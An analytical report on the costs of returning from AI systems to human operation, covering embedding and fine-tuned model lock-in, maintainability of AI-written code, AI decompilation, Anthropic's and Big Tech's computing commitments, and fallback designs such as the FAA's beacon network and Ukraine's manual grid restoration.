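Replacing embeddings can take much longer when other models depend on them. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes a service in which each new version of the embeddings forced engineers to retrain the models that used them, which could take months or even quarters. The engineers avoided this retraining by using a formula to convert new embeddings into the old form, and they found no loss of quality.

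Such a conversion seems to work much less well between models trained by separate teams. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, tested ways of reusing old embeddings on 27 pairs of models. In a typical pair, the old model put 83 percent of the relevant documents in its first ten results, and the new one put 88 percent there. When a learned rotation translated the new model's queries for use with the old embeddings, the figure fell to about 41 percent. The best of five kinds of translation reached only 56 percent, so keeping the old model would have given better results. Translation beat the old model only between two models from the same family, and by a margin too small to matter.

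Zhao and colleagues had more success with a gradual change. Each search uses the old embeddings to select *K* candidates, which the new model then embeds and ranks. After *m* searches of *N* documents, the expected share embedded by the new model is at most 1 − (1 − *K*/*N*)^*m*. With 50 candidates per search, a million searches would on average cover at most 39 percent of the insurer's passages. The rest still need embedding before the insurer can retire the old system, so the method only postpones the cost. It also needs the old model to process each new query, so it fails if the old supplier has withdrawn that model.

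### When the original text is gone

If the insurer keeps its documents, its staff lose little without AI. They can still open the files and search for words, but they can no longer search by meaning, so they might miss the letter about water damage unless they think to search for that phrase.

If the insurer has kept only the embeddings, it has no text for people to read or for a new supplier's model to embed. Software can sometimes reconstruct short texts from their embeddings, but the insurer could not rely on it for the exact wording of a policy. Even at $1 per passage, finding or recreating the documents would cost $100 million, over 15,000 times the price of re-embedding them. Laws on data export would not help much, because the exported embeddings would still be unreadable lists of numbers.

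Keeping the text takes little storage. A list of 3,072 numbers takes up about 12 kilobytes at four bytes per number, while a 500-token passage of English takes up about two. The insurer would save only about a seventh of its storage by deleting the text.

A partial loss is more likely. An insurer might keep an AI-written summary of each letter and delete the original. People can read the summary, but it may leave out a sentence that matters in a dispute.

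### Fine-tuned models

A fine-tuned model is a general AI model trained further on a customer's examples, such as the insurer's past claims and the decisions its staff made. The supplier usually keeps this model on its own computers, so the customer cannot take it elsewhere.

The supplier can also withdraw a fine-tuned model. OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to newcomers in May 2026 and will stop existing customers from training new models on 6 January 2027. Each fine-tuned model shuts down when its base model does, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is 14 January 2027. A customer who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 in the first days of January could use the result for less than two weeks. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were due to shut down in October 2026, according to OpenAI's documentation.

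Fine-tuned models can also fail when general models do not. In *Gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini family fine-tuned models failing* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer described losing access to all its fine-tuned models one evening in February while the general models kept working. This is a single customer's account, but it illustrates a practical difference, since a company using a general model with a good prompt would have kept working that evening.

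The training examples matter more than the model. Another supplier can use them to train a replacement, or the insurer can use them to test whether a newer general model needs extra training. New claims staff could also learn from them if each includes the reasons for the decision. A file that only pairs claim numbers with "pay" or "refuse" would teach staff very little, though it may be enough to train a model.

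### Interfaces and records for AI agents

An interface for agents lets a program send a request and receive a structured answer, with no buttons or menus. These interfaces need not be tied to one supplier. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a hobby project that ran agents from Anthropic and OpenAI side by side. The agents examined a finished program through a common connector that works without a screen, and the choice of software for running them "barely mattered".

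If an insurer removed its claims screens after AI agents took over, it would have to rebuild them before a clerk could settle a claim. Written material is easier for people and AI models to share. OpenAI publishes an index of its documentation and a plain-text copy of each page for AI models, and people can read both in a text editor.

How easily a company can move its material also depends on where the material is kept. OpenAI scheduled its stored prompts and Agent Builder, a tool for assembling agents, to shut down on 30 November 2026. Customers could copy the prompts into their own programs because, like Maven's, they were only text. Customers who had built agents in Agent Builder had to rebuild them elsewhere or move them to another OpenAI product, which also required converting them.

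Agents' working notes are the least dependable records. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) contrasts them with traditional engineering documents, which people approve and keep in numbered versions. Agents constantly produce plans, memory files and drafts, then overwrite or discard many of them. If an agent refused a claim because of a note it has since overwritten, neither a clerk nor another supplier's model can find out why.

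Heumann's project avoided this problem with little effort. Its agents posted messages in a Discord chat channel and tracked their tasks on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, with one entry for each source file. People could follow the work and talk to the agents without access to the computers that ran them.

### How well people can maintain AI-written code

Any programmer can open AI-written code, but they may not be able to understand and change it. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reports the most direct test of this, a randomised trial in two phases. Developers first wrote software with or without AI assistants, and new participants then extended those programs without AI. Participants who received AI-assisted code were not clearly faster or slower than the others, and any speed advantage was small and statistically unreliable.

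That is encouraging for a return to human developers, with two reservations. The AI in the trial assisted human developers, whereas today's agents write whole programs on their own. Also, all the second-phase participants worked on somebody else's code. In a real company, the person who wrote a program is often still around to explain it, but nobody can explain a program that an agent wrote and no human ever studied.

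*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) studied pairs of successive changes to the same software, in which either an agent or a person made the first change and an agent made the second. The second change was harder to make when an agent had made the first, and the difficulty compounded as the code was reused and extended. Because agents always made the second change, the result is stronger evidence about continuing with AI than about how people would cope with agents' code.

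*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares code from five agents with human code in real projects, covering fault-prone patterns, code structure, how often developers later rewrote or reverted the code, and how people reviewed it. On several measures, the agents differed more from one another than from people. An insurer's choice of agent may therefore affect its future maintenance costs as much as its decision to use one.

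*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared matched pairs of programs and found that what makes code easier for people to maintain seems to help agents too. If so, a company has a reason to keep its code readable even if it never expects to go back to human programmers. Some programmers, however, argue that tidy code no longer matters once machines read it.

After a month, Heumann's agents had produced code that was easy to read but contained invented logic and incorrect data structures. A separate agent was supposed to catch such errors, but it often accepted the explanations the first agents had left in their comments. A human newcomer might well have done the same. Schieferdecker cites a similar finding from an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to think it was secure.

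The amount of code may matter more than its quality. Suppose one developer can maintain 50,000 lines, and agents have expanded the insurer's software from 1 million lines to 5 million. Even if every line is as clear as before, the insurer would need 100 developers instead of 20. None of these studies measures the cost of those extra developers, because they compare individual programs or changes.

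Developers would also write new code more slowly. Schieferdecker cites field experiments in which 4,867 developers completed 26 percent more tasks on average with an AI assistant, though the results varied a lot. If losing the assistant reversed that gain, a company with 100 developers would have to hire 26 more to complete the same amount of work. The number would probably be far higher where agents do most of the programming. An outage of a coding tool could give a company a rough measure of its dependence if it recorded how much its developers finished without the tool. But many developers would put off their hardest tasks during a short outage, so the result could overstate or understate their dependence.

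### Software production lock-in

Companies have long depended on suppliers of finished software. Schieferdecker argues that AI agents move this dependence one step back, to the means of making software. The chapter separates three levels:

- System lock-in ties a company's programs to a particular platform.
- Infrastructure lock-in ties its computing to a particular provider.
- Software production lock-in ties its ability to create and change programs to a particular AI model or platform.

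The third kind of asset specificity develops as a company adapts its agents' workflows, tests, stored knowledge and developers' skills to one supplier's AI. An insurer, for example, could own all of its code and still need that supplier to change it.

*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) disputes how serious this is, arguing that dependence on an AI supplier is easier to escape than dependence on a supplier of finished software, because several companies offer comparable models and the code is portable. Heumann's mixture of agents supports this, as does the Pentagon's transfer of most of its classified work off Claude in about six months. On present evidence, lock-in to a single AI supplier looks fairly weak in software production.

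Schieferdecker's definition leaves out dependence on AI in general, which having a choice of suppliers does not reduce. *You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver* (2026) comes closer to this problem by arguing that AI lets more people make software while the means of production, such as models and cloud platforms, become more centralised.

### How AI lowers the cost of conversion

The best argument against worrying about this is that AI also makes conversion much cheaper. If agents can rewrite a program in days, the platform it was built for matters less.

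The clearest evidence comes from video games. Companies normally sell games as machine code, which people can barely read, and keep the readable source code to themselves. Hobbyists rebuild the source code through decompilation. In the strictest version, they write code that produces a byte-for-byte copy of the original program. This used to take a team of volunteers years. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that AI has made the work so easy that decomp.dev, a site where hobbyists shared tools and tracked their progress, announced on 15 October that it was closing.

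In Heumann's project, for example, agents spent three months rebuilding a first-person shooter and used more than 500 billion tokens. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, released in 2009. By October, 83 percent of the rebuilt functions matched the original byte for byte.

TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* gives three reasons for the sudden progress. Volunteers had already done years of work on many of the games, the tools had matured, and an agent can check its own work automatically by comparing the result with the original. Heumann's first month shows how much automatic checking matters. Much of the code was wrong, but the team thought it was good because the game started and loaded its maps. They concluded that they needed an automatic check that would pass or fail each function.

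Businesses can use the same method wherever they can compare old and new results. TechSpot gives the example of overnight processing at a bank, where a rewritten program should produce the same output as the old one. Koebler also describes AI-written copies of Adobe and Microsoft Office programs that mostly work. The legal status of these copies is unclear, but a supplier would find it much harder to hold up a customer that could cheaply replace the supplier's software.

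### Why a return to people benefits less

Cheap conversion lowers only one item in the cost of returning to human operation. In this invented example, the insurer faces the same conversion cost whether it changes supplier or goes back to people:

| | Change of supplier | Return to people |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Hiring and training | $100,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Lost output | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
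| **Total** | **$1,200,000** | **$4,000,000** |
| **Total if AI cuts conversion by 90 percent** | **$300,000** | **$3,100,000** |

AI reduces the cost of changing supplier by three quarters, but the cost of returning to people by less than a quarter.

The conversion may need AI, but a company that changes supplier can have the new supplier's agents do the work. An insurer that chooses to go back to people can have its current agents do it before switching them off. They could rebuild the claims screens, turn their notes into plain English and write a manual for the software. But if the insurer lost all its AI systems at once, its staff would have to do this work by hand.

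Open-source licences have long allowed anyone to change a program, and AI now makes that right practical for people who cannot code. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) argues that this freedom is secure only if the AI tools are open too. An insurer that kept an open model on its own computers could convert its software even after its suppliers had gone, but it would still depend on AI.

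Work meant for people is also harder to check. A computer can compare two programs byte for byte, but only a clerk can show whether a manual makes sense. A clear manual can also be wrong, because an agent can write an explanation that doesn't match what the code does. The insurer would have to test the manual with real staff and real claims.

Fewer people may be able to do such conversions by hand in future. Encounter, the administrator of decomp.dev, wrote that good AI decompilation still needs human guidance and review, but that AI had broken the decompilation community. Some newcomers took volunteers' unfinished projects and had AI complete them without contributing anything back. If volunteers give up as a result, they will get less practice at a skill that a company without AI might one day need.

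## Data centres and long-term computing contracts

An insurer that uses AI agents may own its documents and code, but it usually rents the computers that run the agents. Other companies build or lease the data centres that hold those computers, often under contracts that last for decades. These contracts could affect whether the insurer goes back to having people do the work, because suppliers that owe hundreds of billions of dollars for computing have a strong reason to keep their customers. The contracts do not change what the insurer would pay to rebuild its claims screens.

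### Which parts of a data centre are specific

An AI data centre is a building full of specialised chips, along with the power, cooling and network they need. The service lives in the table are rough figures, and the other entries are inferences from how each part works.

| Part | Other uses | Service life | Resale value if demand for AI fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and building | Ordinary computing, or a warehouse after refitting | Decades | Depends on the location |
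| Power connection | Any heavy user of electricity on the same site | Decades | High where the grid is short of capacity |
| Cooling | Other densely packed computers | 15 to 25 years | Low, because it is expensive to remove |
| Chips | Other AI companies, some scientific computing | About 5 years | Low, because many owners would be selling at once |
| Network | Cables to the site suit any data centre, switches inside suit other large clusters | Decades for cables, about 5 years for switches | Low for the switches |

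The power connection is probably the least specific part of a data centre. TeraWulf started out mining bitcoin, which also needs a lot of electricity, and now leases sites to AI companies. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, lists a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a TeraWulf campus in Kentucky among Anthropic's commitments. The length of the lease suggests that the tenant expects the site to be useful for more than ten years.

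Chips lose value much sooner than the buildings that house them. In its annual report for 2024, Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers and network equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of development in AI. A five-year-old chip may still work, but newer ones do more with the same electricity.

Lenders also seem unwilling to rely on the resale value of chips. A company set up for the purpose has bought Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. According to capefearadvisors, it carries about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, guarantees $29 billion of it. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written before the deal closed, reported that Broadcom would support the chips' residual value, meaning their value when the lease ends. Lenders would need this support less if they were confident that the chips would sell for a good price.

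For now, the chips have several possible users. SpaceX told investors that its clusters could run its own AI, such as Grok 5, or serve outside customers such as Anthropic (quoted in Willison, 2026). If Anthropic left, SpaceX could use the clusters itself.

A data centre's specificity depends on how many customers leave. If one insurer goes back to human workers, another AI user can take over its share of the chips, but if most customers do the same, few users are left to take them over and the chips lose most of their value. The aerospace plants that Ramey and Shapiro studied had the same problem, since the firms best able to use their equipment were short of money at the same time.

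### Take-or-pay contracts

A take-or-pay contract requires the buyer to pay for an agreed amount even if it uses less. If an AI company commits to buying $100 million of computing a year but uses only 60 percent of it, it still pays the full $100 million, so each unit it uses costs 67 percent more than planned.

The supplier wants a long-term contract because it is building capacity for a particular buyer, which makes the data centre a dedicated asset in Williamson's sense. Guaranteed income also makes it easier for the supplier to borrow. The buyer gets a lower price in return. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 and said it cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year commitments.

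A take-or-pay contract protects the seller only as far as the buyer can pay. American gas pipeline companies signed many such contracts before demand fell in the 1980s, and many of these companies later settled with gas producers for far less than the contracts required.

The exit terms of a computing contract matter as much as its total value. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but that either side can leave with 90 days' notice. At the full rate, Anthropic is therefore committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time, a twelfth of the nearly $45 billion total.

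### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic disclosed its total commitments while preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed its first prospectus on 26 October 2026 and an amended one on 2 November. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the amended version put the total at about $895.4 billion, most of it for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives the timing and conditions:

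| Commitment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Due in the year after 30 September 2026 | $69.8 billion |
| Due by the end of 2030, including that year | $447.5 billion |
| Due later, nearly all of it by 2045 | $447.9 billion |
| **Total** | **$895.4 billion** |
| Part of the total with termination rights or unmet conditions | $213.8 billion |
| Estimated payments outside the total | $150 billion to $175 billion |

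The total covers purchase agreements and leases, including leases that have not started and deals signed after September. It leaves out computing arrangements with no fixed price, which account for the last row. Another amendment, on 10 November, raised the total slightly, to $900.9 billion.

Anthropic has $895.4 billion in AI commitments, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor its suppliers have the right to terminate about $682 billion of this, and that portion has no conditions still to be met. Conditions on the rest include suppliers being able to raise money, secure sites and get permits. Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon regardless of use, with some contractual exceptions.

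These are large sums even for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion, which is slightly less than it has to pay in the first year. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the commitments average about $116 billion a year, so revenue has to keep growing quickly to cover them.

Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it much less than it has committed to pay for computing. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and that much of the company's revenue is not backed by long-term commitments. In June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of work that Anthropic had not yet delivered (its "remaining performance obligations"). Anthropic's own payments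 due in the first year are over six times that amount.

Anthropic has some protection. Nolan puts its cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion, about twice the first year's commitments. In December 2025 remarks reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. He also explained that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in. If it buys too little, customers may go to a competitor.

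A plan for slow growth is not necessarily a plan for customers going back to people, which would make revenue fall.

### What the $3 trillion includes

The cloud providers have made even larger commitments. In October 2026, Bloomberg put the total for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at over $3 trillion, according to Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026). IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report, divides this into $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases, such as equipment, construction and energy.

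Alphabet accounts for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its figure a year earlier. Meta accounts for over $800 billion, almost half of it for data-centre leases that have not begun. Some of these leases last 30 years.

The count measures AI spending only roughly, because it includes some of Meta's consumer devices and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon, and excludes leases already in force and existing debt. The five companies also disclose their commitments in different ways, which makes the figures hard to compare.

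Much of this money does not yet appear as debt. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley analysis that found the same five companies had $1.1 trillion of data-centre leases that had not begun and so were not on their balance sheets.

Adding Anthropic's $895.4 billion to the $3 trillion would count some of the same capacity twice, because Anthropic's payments to Google help cover data centres that Google has itself promised to pay for.

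### What coal contracts suggest about computing contracts

The theory of asset specificity predicts that two firms will sign longer contracts when each has more to lose if the relationship ends. The best-known test is Paul Joskow's *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments* (1987), which examined nearly 300 contracts between American coal suppliers and electric utilities.

Joskow used three signs that a mine and a power station depended on each other. The first was whether the power station stood beside the mine. The second was the region the coal came from, because western coal came from a few large mines served by few railways, while eastern buyers could choose among many mines and routes. The third was how much coal the utility bought each year, since a mine that expands for one large customer has trouble replacing that customer.

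All three measures of asset specificity were associated with longer contracts. Other things being equal, contracts for power stations beside a mine lasted over a decade longer than others, and contracts for western coal lasted about a decade longer than those for eastern coal. These results strongly support the theory because the differences are large and three separate measures agree.

Much less information about computing contracts is public. The table uses contract lengths from Bloomberg, IT之家, capefearadvisors and Inter Capital's *meet the father of claude*.

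| Buyer and supplier | Length | What the supplier provides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and SpaceX | 3 years, with 90 days' notice | Clusters that SpaceX can also use itself |
| Anthropic, Google and Broadcom | 2027 to 2031 | Google's own type of chip |
| Anthropic and Amazon | 10 years | Amazon's own types of chip |
| Anthropic and TeraWulf | 20 years | A campus due in 2027 and 2028 |
| Meta and its landlords | Up to 30 years | Data centres not yet in use |

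The pattern roughly fits Joskow's result. The shortest contract is for computers that SpaceX could easily use for something else, and the longest are for buildings that someone has to construct or prepare for the tenant.

But there are other explanations. Buildings last longer than chips, so a building's lease would probably be longer even if any tenant could use the building. Lenders may also insist on a contract that lasts as long as the loan. Joskow could compare hundreds of contracts for the same product, whereas these five are for different things.

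Distance also matters less for data centres than for coal plants. A power station beside a mine depends on that mine because coal is expensive to move, but data is cheap to move, so a data centre in Kentucky can serve an insurer in California as easily as one next door. Its site ties it to the local power supply much more than to any customer. A better test would compare contracts for similar buildings and check whether those with few possible tenants had longer contracts than those with many.

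### Who would lose if customers went back to people

One customer's return to working without AI would hardly matter. Rijo reports that Anthropic has about 250 customers that each spent over $10 million in a year, and more than 11,900 that spent at least $100,000. The losses described here would occur only if many of them stopped using AI altogether. If they only switched suppliers, Anthropic would lose revenue, but someone would still need the chips.

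AI companies would lose money first, because their revenue would fall immediately while they still owed payments under their take-or-pay contracts. They could use the spare capacity to train new models, but that would bring in money only if customers wanted those models.

Cloud providers would be the next to lose money if OpenAI or Anthropic could not pay for the computing they have contracted. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* estimates that the two companies account for over $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion of future revenue that large cloud providers have under contract. Amazon also owns part of Anthropic, so if Anthropic could not pay, Amazon would lose both a customer and much of its investment. Inter Capital reports that Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and in April 2026 agreed to add up to $25 billion more.

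Large cloud providers have other businesses to absorb a loss, but smaller ones that rely on loans do not. Henry Blodget, a financial commentator, writes in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* (2026) that CoreWeave and similar companies have borrowed tens of billions of dollars on the assumption that demand for AI computing will keep growing very fast. If it does not, their lenders would have a claim on chips that were falling in value. In the lease of Google's chips to Anthropic, Broadcom would bear much of the loss through its guarantee.

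Power utilities would lose money if they built lines and substations for data centres that later closed. They would try to recover the cost from other customers, so households could pay part of it. Some regulators have acted on this risk. In 2025 Ohio's utilities commission required large new data centres served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. This take-or-pay requirement moves the risk back to the data centre's owner.

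Towns would lose property tax and some jobs. A town that had borrowed to build roads or water pipes for a data centre would still owe the money. This is an inference, and the loss would vary greatly with each town's tax agreement.

### Whether the commitments make a return harder

For the most part, trillions of dollars of commitments do not prevent a customer from going back, because a supplier's contract with Google does not change the customer's own conversion or training costs. The commitments can affect the customer only through how suppliers respond to them.

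| Possible effect | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum purchases | Anthropic offers discounts in return for multi-year minimum spending | Minimums will delay some returns to people |
| Lower prices | Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million in one quarter | Computing commitments were part of the reason |
| Lobbying | Nothing that ties it to these commitments | Suppliers will oppose rules that favour human work |

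Of these effects, only minimum purchase commitments directly raise the cost of returning to human operation. Jeremy Kahn reports that Anthropic has increasingly tried to move business customers to non-cancellable multi-year deals with a fixed minimum spend and cheaper tokens. If an insurer commits to spending $2 million a year for three years and goes back to human staff after one year, it still owes $4 million. That is a contract exit payment, like the one Kroger made to Ocado, although the insurer accepted this one in exchange for a discount. An insurer that thinks it might leave can refuse the discount and keep paying by usage.

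A supplier can sometimes keep a customer by cutting its price, even if human labour would still be cheaper. In a hypothetical example, an insurer pays $1 million a year for AI and could have people do the same work for $900,000. Switching back would cost $600,000 upfront, or $60,000 a year at a 10 percent cost of capital. The insurer should switch, because the $100,000 annual saving exceeds that cost. If the supplier cuts its price to $950,000, the saving falls to $50,000 and the insurer should stay.

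Whether the supplier offers the $950,000 price depends on its own computing contracts. Suppose the computing for this customer costs the supplier $970,000 a year. If the supplier could cancel the computing, it would let the insurer go rather than accept $950,000. Under a take-or-pay contract, it owes the $970,000 either way, so it is much better off accepting $950,000 unless it has another use for the capacity. The insurer then stays on AI because of the supplier's commitment and pays less than before, though going back would still cost it $600,000.

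The price cuts at Anthropic are weak evidence that this is already happening. They came partly from lower prices on new model versions and partly from contractual discounts, and Nolan suggests that competition from cheaper models may be the cause. Anthropic was also buying extra computing at short notice that quarter, which suggests it had no spare capacity to fill. The incentive should grow if demand ever falls below the amount of computing Anthropic has promised to buy.

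A price cut can still make a later return more expensive, because hiring and training cost more the longer the insurer waits.

Lobbying would be the most worrying response, because customers who can refuse a discount would still have to follow a law. A supplier might oppose a rule that required people to make certain decisions, or ask for subsidies that kept AI cheap. AI companies compete for customers, but they all lose if customers go back to using people, so they have a reason to lobby together. They would have much the same reason without take-or-pay contracts, since any industry prefers more demand, but the contracts give them more to lose and give cloud providers, lenders and utilities a reason to support them.

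Even if many AI suppliers went bankrupt, their customers might not go back to human workers. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and lasts five years, and the electricity to run and cool it costs $850 a year. A company deciding whether to buy the chip needs it to earn at least $6,850 a year, ignoring interest and other costs. After the purchase, the $30,000 is a sunk cost, so the owner is better off running the chip than shutting it down if it earns more than $850 a year. A new owner that bought the chips cheaply from a bankrupt company could therefore charge far less than the old one, making it harder for human workers to compete with AI on price.

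## Design choices that preserve human operation

An organisation controls how it designs its own premises, records and contracts, but not what its AI supplier has promised to pay for chips. Specialised assets usually cost less to run than general-purpose ones, but they cost more to redirect. A storage hall with aisles wide enough for people holds less stock than one built only for robots. Its owner bears that cost every year the robots work, like an insurance premium, in exchange for a cheaper return to human operation.

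### When the premium is worth paying

Paying extra for a design that preserves human operation is worthwhile when the extra cost is less than the chance of returning to human operation multiplied by the conversion cost avoided. Suppose wide aisles add 3 units to the lifetime cost of a hall and would save 15 units in conversion if people took over again. The owner breaks even at a 20 percent chance of return, because 20 percent of 15 is 3.

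That sum treats the saving as immediate. If the return lies years ahead, the saving is worth less today and the chance has to be higher. At a 10 percent cost of capital:

| When people would return | Value today of saving 15 | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 15.0 | 20% |
| After 5 years | 9.3 | 32% |
| After 10 years | 5.8 | 52% |
| After 15 years | 3.6 | 84% |

Beyond about 17 years, even a certain return would not justify the wide aisles.

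Discounting matters much less for a fallback that the owner pays for year by year, such as a maintenance contract on manual equipment, because each payment buys protection for the same year. If the contract costs 0.3 a year, which also has a present value of 3 if paid forever, the owner breaks even when the chance of returning is 2 percent each year. The owner can also stop paying once the risk has passed.

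The rule understates the value of a flexible design in one respect, because owners are more likely to return to human operation when doing so is cheap. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI becomes so expensive that the owner would return at any conversion cost, and another 20 percent chance that using people becomes better by only 8, too little to justify spending 15 on conversion. The rule counts only the first possibility and gives an expected saving of 1.5. But the owner of the flexible hall would also return in the second case and gain 8, which adds 1.6 to the expected value. The total of 3.1 just covers the premium.

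Nobody knows these chances precisely, but working out the break-even figure still helps, because a manager who can't say whether the chance is 15 or 25 percent may be sure that it is above 5 percent.

### The FAA's reduced network of radio beacons

American aviation has a public example of such a premium, though it involves satellite navigation, not AI. A very high frequency omnidirectional range, or VOR, is a ground beacon whose radio signal lets an aircraft's receiver work out its direction from the beacon. Pilots using VORs fly from one beacon to the next. With GPS, they can fly straight between any two points while a computer does most of the navigation. Going back to beacons therefore means using an older method that leaves more of the work to the pilot.

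According to a 2011 proposal by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, the country had 967 of these beacons. They cost over $110 million a year to operate, more than 80 percent were past their economic service life, and replacing them all would have cost over $1 billion. But interference can block GPS signals, and government tests regularly block them in some regions. The FAA decided to close some beacons and keep the rest as a backup.

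The FAA's *Provision of Navigation Services for the Next Generation Air Transportation System (NextGen)* (2016) sets out which beacons to keep. From anywhere in the contiguous United States, a pilot without GPS must be able to reach an airport within 100 nautical miles (185 kilometres) and land there using instruments. Pilots must also be able to receive a beacon's signal at 5,000 feet or more above the ground. The FAA also chose to keep most beacons in the western mountains, along with those that serve ocean arrivals or the military.

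A smaller network could meet this rule because the FAA extended a beacon's approved range at 5,000 feet from 40 to 70 nautical miles, which roughly triples the area each beacon covers. The FAA had to check the signals with test flights and publish the new limits, but aircraft owners didn't need new receivers.

The FAA's *Backup Navigation During a GPS Disruption* (2025), a briefing for pilots, reports that by July 2025 the agency had closed 200 beacons, intended to close another 102 and planned to keep 594. The FAA had also designated 194 fallback airports. At the 2011 average running cost of about $114,000 per beacon, keeping 594 would cost roughly $68 million a year. If a serious GPS outage happened once every ten years, the beacons would have to prevent about $680 million of losses each time to be worth keeping. That threshold is rough because the cost figure is old and some of the losses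 would be lives.

In April 2026, *FAA Navigation Programs Update* (Lawrence, 2026) cited funding constraints and agency priorities as the reasons for closing the FAA's programme that July. By April, the FAA had shut 215 beacons. It was revising the list of beacons to keep and expected to add some, so the 594 in its last full plan is not a final count.

Closing the programme ends the reorganisation, but the FAA still has to maintain more than 700 beacons. Most of its ground navigation equipment is over 30 years old. In September 2024 the FAA still planned to replace the ageing equipment it kept. By April 2026 it had no contract for buying new beacons and could not afford to develop one. One option Lawrence lists is taking parts from one beacon to repair others.

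In the FAA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Submission* (2025), the capital budget line that covers the upkeep of beacons, landing systems and runway lights also fell, from $60 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025. The FAA requested $4.15 million for 2026, but that money is for equipment that measures visibility on runways.

Coverage also has gaps. The FAA's *Distribution of known areas of low-altitude VOR gaps in coverage* (2026), a proposal to its charting group, attributes them to the programme's early end and to signals that proved weaker than expected in test flights. Many beacons are out of service and each has different limits, so pilots cannot be expected to work out where they would have no signal. The proposal recommends shading those areas on charts.

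A pilot also needs a working beacon receiver and recent practice using it. Private aircraft equipped with the FAA's Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), which makes GPS more accurate, do not have to carry other navigation equipment. The FAA urges pilots to keep flying beacon approaches and tells them in a briefing, "Don't load the VOR approach into your GPS!!", because doing so gives them no practice for a GPS failure.

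In January 2026, disturbances in the upper atmosphere knocked out vertical landing guidance from WAAS across its whole service area, though simpler approaches still worked. The FAA's decision to keep a backup looks sound, but the agency funded the network with less care than it put into the design.

### Restoring Ukraine's power by hand

On 23 December 2015, a cyberattack cut off electricity to nearly 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, according to *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre. The operators could not restart the system remotely, but their substations still had Soviet-era manual controls, so crews drove out, found the opened circuit breakers and restored power by hand. E&E News reported in 2016 that this took less than six hours.

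The equipment mattered because it worked without the control software. The crews mattered as much, because they knew where the substations were and what to do there. The utilities apparently still had the old controls because they had never removed them, not because they had kept them as a precaution.

The recovery restored basic service, but the utilities kept running under constraints afterwards, and the return to human operation was temporary. The recovery is strong evidence that manual controls can restore basic service quickly, but weaker evidence that people could have run the network manually for months.

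### What each design choice protects

An organisation that wants to keep human operation possible has at least five options. They protect against different losses, and some mainly make it easier to change supplier.

| Design choice | If the organisation changes supplier | If it returns to people |
|---|---|---|
| Manual controls | Little help | Staff can use the equipment with little conversion |
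| Human-readable originals | The new AI can process them | Staff can read them |
| Standard interfaces | The new system fits more easily | Little help without screens for staff |
| Parallel human-run site | A better bargaining position | Staff, routines and premises already exist |
| Contract terms | Lower exit costs and access to data | Lower exit costs, but no staff |

### Manual controls

Manual controls let a person operate a machine without rebuilding it, but they add parts, take up space and need maintenance. The evidence includes Ukraine's substations, Auckland's converted carriers, and the steering wheels that let staff move stalled robotaxis.

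The number of trained people limits how much manual controls can do. Marty Edwards, who then led the US government's response team for industrial cyberattacks, told E&E News that manual operation is easier when staff work in one small region than when sites are scattered across several states. If 25 crews each need two hours per substation, including the drive, they can visit 50 substations in four hours. Visiting 500 would take them 40 hours, and longer drives would add to that.

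The same report quotes Tom Fanning, then head of the American utility Southern Company, as saying that the industry could run its grid manually because "We used to do it." That experience is of little help if the people who have it have retired. Manual controls also can't serve as a fallback if their signals pass through the software they are meant to replace.

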